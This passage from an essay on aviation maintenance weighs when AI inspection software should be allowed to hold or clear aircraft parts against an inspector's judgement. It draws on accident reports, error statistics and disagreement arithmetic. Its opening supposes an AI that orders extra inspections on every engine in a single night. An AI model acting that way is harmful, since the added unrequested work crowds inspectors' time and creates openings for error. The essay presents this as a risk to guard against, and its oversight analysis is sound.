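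A similar error occurred on a BAe 146, a four-engine jet, when a person with no engine training fitted chip detectors without oil seals in all four engines during a single shift (Flight Safety Foundation, 1999). An AI system that ordered an extra check on every engine and scheduled them all for one night to save time would create the same opportunity for error.

*Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance* (2025), by Daniele Scarpazza and Joseph Hutter, estimates the risk from maintenance in American private and other non-airline flying. In the first hour after an inspection, the risk of an accident or serious incident caused by the aircraft alone was 33.8% above the baseline. It returned to the baseline after about 31 hours. The accident database has no record of uneventful flights, so Scarpazza and Hutter used accidents with purely human causes as a reasonable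 but rough substitute for how much flying people did at each stage after an inspection. The increase may include early failures of new parts as well as mechanics' mistakes, and the percentage can't be applied directly to airlines, which have different aircraft and procedures.

In a 1978 study that AIN describes, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines found that 89% of the items they analysed had no age at which wear made failure more likely. Replacing or overhauling those items at a fixed age could not make them more reliable, and an overhaul could introduce early failures. This is a strong argument against unnecessary overhauls but a much weaker one against looking for cracks, because an inspection can find damage without replacing a working part.

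Even an inspection that disturbs nothing takes an inspector's time. Suppose a hangar has 40 inspector hours tonight and 36 hours of required work. If software orders eight extra one-hour inspections, the team is four hours short, and inspectors will have to hurry or managers postpone something. Postponing a cabin inspection may be harmless, but hurrying through a crack inspection to make room for eight doubtful alerts would make the airline less safe.

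An airline could give the software a budget, in this case four hours a night, and require an engineer to approve anything beyond it. The engineer would then have to choose which work to delay, instead of leaving that decision to whoever ran out of time first. The budget should not be a reason to ignore a serious alert. If the extra inspection matters more than the next morning's first flight, the engineer should delay the flight.

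### The case for delegating more

People make many of the errors that automation is supposed to prevent. *Maintenance Error*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, gives figures from a group of British maintenance organisations. Installation errors made up 39% of the total, damage through inattention 16%, poor inspection 12% and failure to follow approved data 11%. It would therefore be fairer to compare AI with the inspectors an airline has at four in the morning, some of them on an extra night shift, than with an ideal inspector.

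Software doesn't get tired and applies the same threshold to the last part as to the first. It can also keep checking for patterns across cases that people have closed. Before Eastern 855 lost oil from all three engines, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector knew of all 12 earlier incidents. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) explains that the inspector treated each one as isolated and agreed with the airline's remedy of disciplining or retraining the mechanic. The inspector had not asked for data that would have shown the trend. The NTSB recommended giving inspectors trend information ranked by its importance to safety, which software is well suited to produce. An airline could reasonably let software reopen such a case without anyone's permission.

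Staffing adds to the pressure to delegate. Boeing's *Pilot and Technician Outlook* (2026) forecasts that airlines worldwide will need 728,000 new maintenance technicians over the next 20 years. That number includes replacements for retirees, and it measures demand rather than unfilled jobs. But if an airline can't hire enough inspectors, refusing to use AI may make human inspections more rushed instead of improving them.

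However, the shortage is a better argument for helping technicians than for replacing their judgement. McKinsey's *Aviation's talent turbulence* (2026) estimates that raising technicians' productivity to the level of the top quartile would cut a projected shortage of roughly 61,000 technicians by about 50,000. McKinsey sells advice on productivity, and it may be unrealistic to expect everyone to reach that level. Still, faster searches, better planning and having the right part ready could provide some of that gain without taking any decisions away from engineers.

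The error figures also show a limit to what AI can achieve by making decisions, because the largest category, installation, is physical work. Even perfect crack assessment would not have prevented the 737 incident, in which the engine covers were not put back. A camera that checked for the covers before anyone closed the engine cowlings might have prevented it, and would have needed only the authority to stop the job until someone looked.

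### What the evidence can't yet support

The evidence is weakest for the decisions where an error would be worst. Pratt & Whitney makes hollow titanium fan blades for some Boeing 777 engines, and by 2018 it had inspected 9,606 of them for internal cracks. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a later engine failure, only 17 cracked blades were confirmed between December 2004 and January 2023, not counting three that broke off completely in service. If a developer obtained all 17 and its AI system found every crack, the result would show, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 84%. The usual test requires 29 cracked blades with no misses.

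Developers can add artificial cracks, but then the airline has to trust that real cracks look similar. They can also wait for more real ones, but at about one a year, reaching 29 would take another decade. During that time the manufacturer would probably change the inspection method, as Pratt & Whitney did when it added ultrasonic testing.

This gap in the evidence is more serious when workshops and outside checkers use the same software, because a crack that the software misses in one workshop would probably get past the other workshops and the checkers too.

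Another objection to delegation concerns responsibility, although people often state it weakly. *AI Advises. Humans Decide* (2026), an opinion article from the maintenance company GA Telesis, argues that AI can't hold a mechanic's certificate, explain itself to a regulator or be accountable for a mistake. This is true, but it doesn't show that a human decision-maker would have prevented the mistake.

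Shared responsibility can leave a check undone. The operator and manufacturer of the helicopter G-REDL each thought the other had dealt with what the manual required. With AI, the airline might assume that the supplier had tested the software on the airline's type of repair, while the supplier assumed that the airline would keep its old inspection. Before delegating a decision, the airline and supplier should agree in writing who tests the software, who investigates a missed defect and who can suspend the software's use.

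### If the AI would ground the aircraft and the inspector would not

Even a system with a good record will sometimes reach a different conclusion from an inspector. Whether the system's conclusion should prevail depends on which conclusion would ground the aircraft.

Suppose one part in 1,000 has a crack. The AI finds 99% of cracks and wrongly flags 1% of sound parts. An inspector finds 90% and wrongly flags 2%. If they independently check the same million parts, they will disagree as follows.

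| Disagreement | Parts with a crack | Sound parts | Chance of a real crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the part, inspector passes it | 99 | 9,790 | About 1 in 100 |
| AI passes the part, inspector rejects it | 9 | 19,780 | About 1 in 2,200 |

When the AI flags a part that the inspector has passed, the inspector is right 99% of the time. If the inspector alone decided these cases, the remaining 1% would return 99 cracked parts to service.

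Two failures of the Pratt & Whitney blades show how this can happen. The company's inspection method vibrates the blade so that the two sides of any crack rub together and heat up. A thermal camera records the heat, a computer processes the images and an inspector judges them. The method dates from about 2005, so the software was probably much simpler than a modern AI system.

In February 2018, a blade broke in flight on United Airlines Flight 1175, a Boeing 777 approaching Honolulu. Images of the blade had shown a small indication in 2010 where the crack later broke through, and a larger one in 2015. Both times, inspectors attributed it to the paint used in the test. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021), the inspectors had about 40 hours of on-the-job training, whereas certification in eddy-current inspection requires 40 hours in a classroom and 1,200 hours of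 practical experience. The company had offered a course, but kept both inspectors out of it so they could clear a backlog of blades.

Pratt & Whitney then reviewed its old images. In one set, from 2016, the software had identified two faint indications on a blade. The original inspector had called them "extraneous", probably camera noise or loose grit. The procedure required a second test or a team review, but the NTSB found no evidence of either. The reviewers in 2018 accepted the inspector's judgement. In February 2021 that blade broke on United Flight 328 shortly after take-off from Denver, and the engine caught fire. The crew landed safely, and nobody on either flight was hurt.

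A proven AI system should therefore be able to hold a part that an inspector has passed. The inspector could still dispute the warning, but someone else would have to examine the part before it flew. The 2018 review shows that a second look at the same images may not be enough. A different method would be better. For example, Pratt & Whitney's ultrasonic test can find cracks too small for the thermal method.

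*Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that AI should only support people in high-risk operations and that algorithms should not block human decisions. A hold does block the first inspector's decision, but only until another person makes the final decision. American rules already allow a supervisor in the inspection unit to overrule an inspector, and the same supervisor could resolve the hold.

Holds also cost money, and most will be false alarms. In the example, the airline would have to re-examine 9,889 parts to find 99 cracks. The ultrasonic tests produced indications in 102 real blades. Pratt & Whitney cut open the 15 most likely to be cracked and confirmed cracks in nine. Because removing an engine carries its own risks, engineers should begin with a method that leaves it in place.

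A sudden hold on 200 aircraft would need a different response from a hold on one. The software might have found a real fleet-wide problem, or a faulty overnight update might have caused the holds. Engineers could find out which by quickly examining a few of the aircraft with another method while the rest stayed on the ground.

### If the AI would clear the aircraft and the inspector would not

The best argument for letting AI overrule an inspector is in the second row of the table. When the AI passes a part and the inspector rejects it, the AI is right about 2,199 times out of 2,200. Automatically accepting the AI's answer in these cases would prevent thousands of unnecessary repairs. An airline could reasonably do that for a scratched cabin panel, or any other part whose failure would only cost money.

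Re-examining a rejected part is still worthwhile if its failure could destroy the aircraft. At one hour each, checking 2,200 rejected parts would take one person a little over a year and find one crack that the AI missed. That labor would cost far less than an accident. The real chance of a crack could also be much higher than 1 in 2,200, because the calculation assumes that the AI's errors are random. An inspector may have rejected the part after feeling a rough edge or seeing a line beneath a bracket, where the camera couldn't reach. In that case, the AI's all-clear is almost no evidence about the damage.

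A vote between people and an AI seems like a fair compromise. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks any tie. They reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. In all ten, the tie-break was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

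But tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice after making up their own minds. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If tie-breakers did no better with aircraft parts, a vote would return more than half of the cracked parts in this situation to service. Voting could improve decisions about planning or cosmetic damage, where overall accuracy matters most, but it is a poor way to decide whether a crack exists, because missing one is much worse than a false alarm.

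An inspector's rejection of a critical part should stand until a physical examination explains it. If the line the inspector saw wipes off, it was dirt. If an ultrasonic test suited to the suspected type of crack finds nothing, a qualified person can record the result and release the part. Part 121 prevents production staff from overruling an inspector. Letting software clear the part would weaken that protection, especially if the production department chose the software and its settings.

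Whoever resolves the disagreement should tell the inspector what they found. The Pratt & Whitney inspector who last passed the blade from Flight 1175 said engineers never told inspectors whether the blades they rejected were really cracked. The NTSB named this lack of feedback as a contributing cause of the failure. The AI's developers need the same results, including those for parts the software passed.
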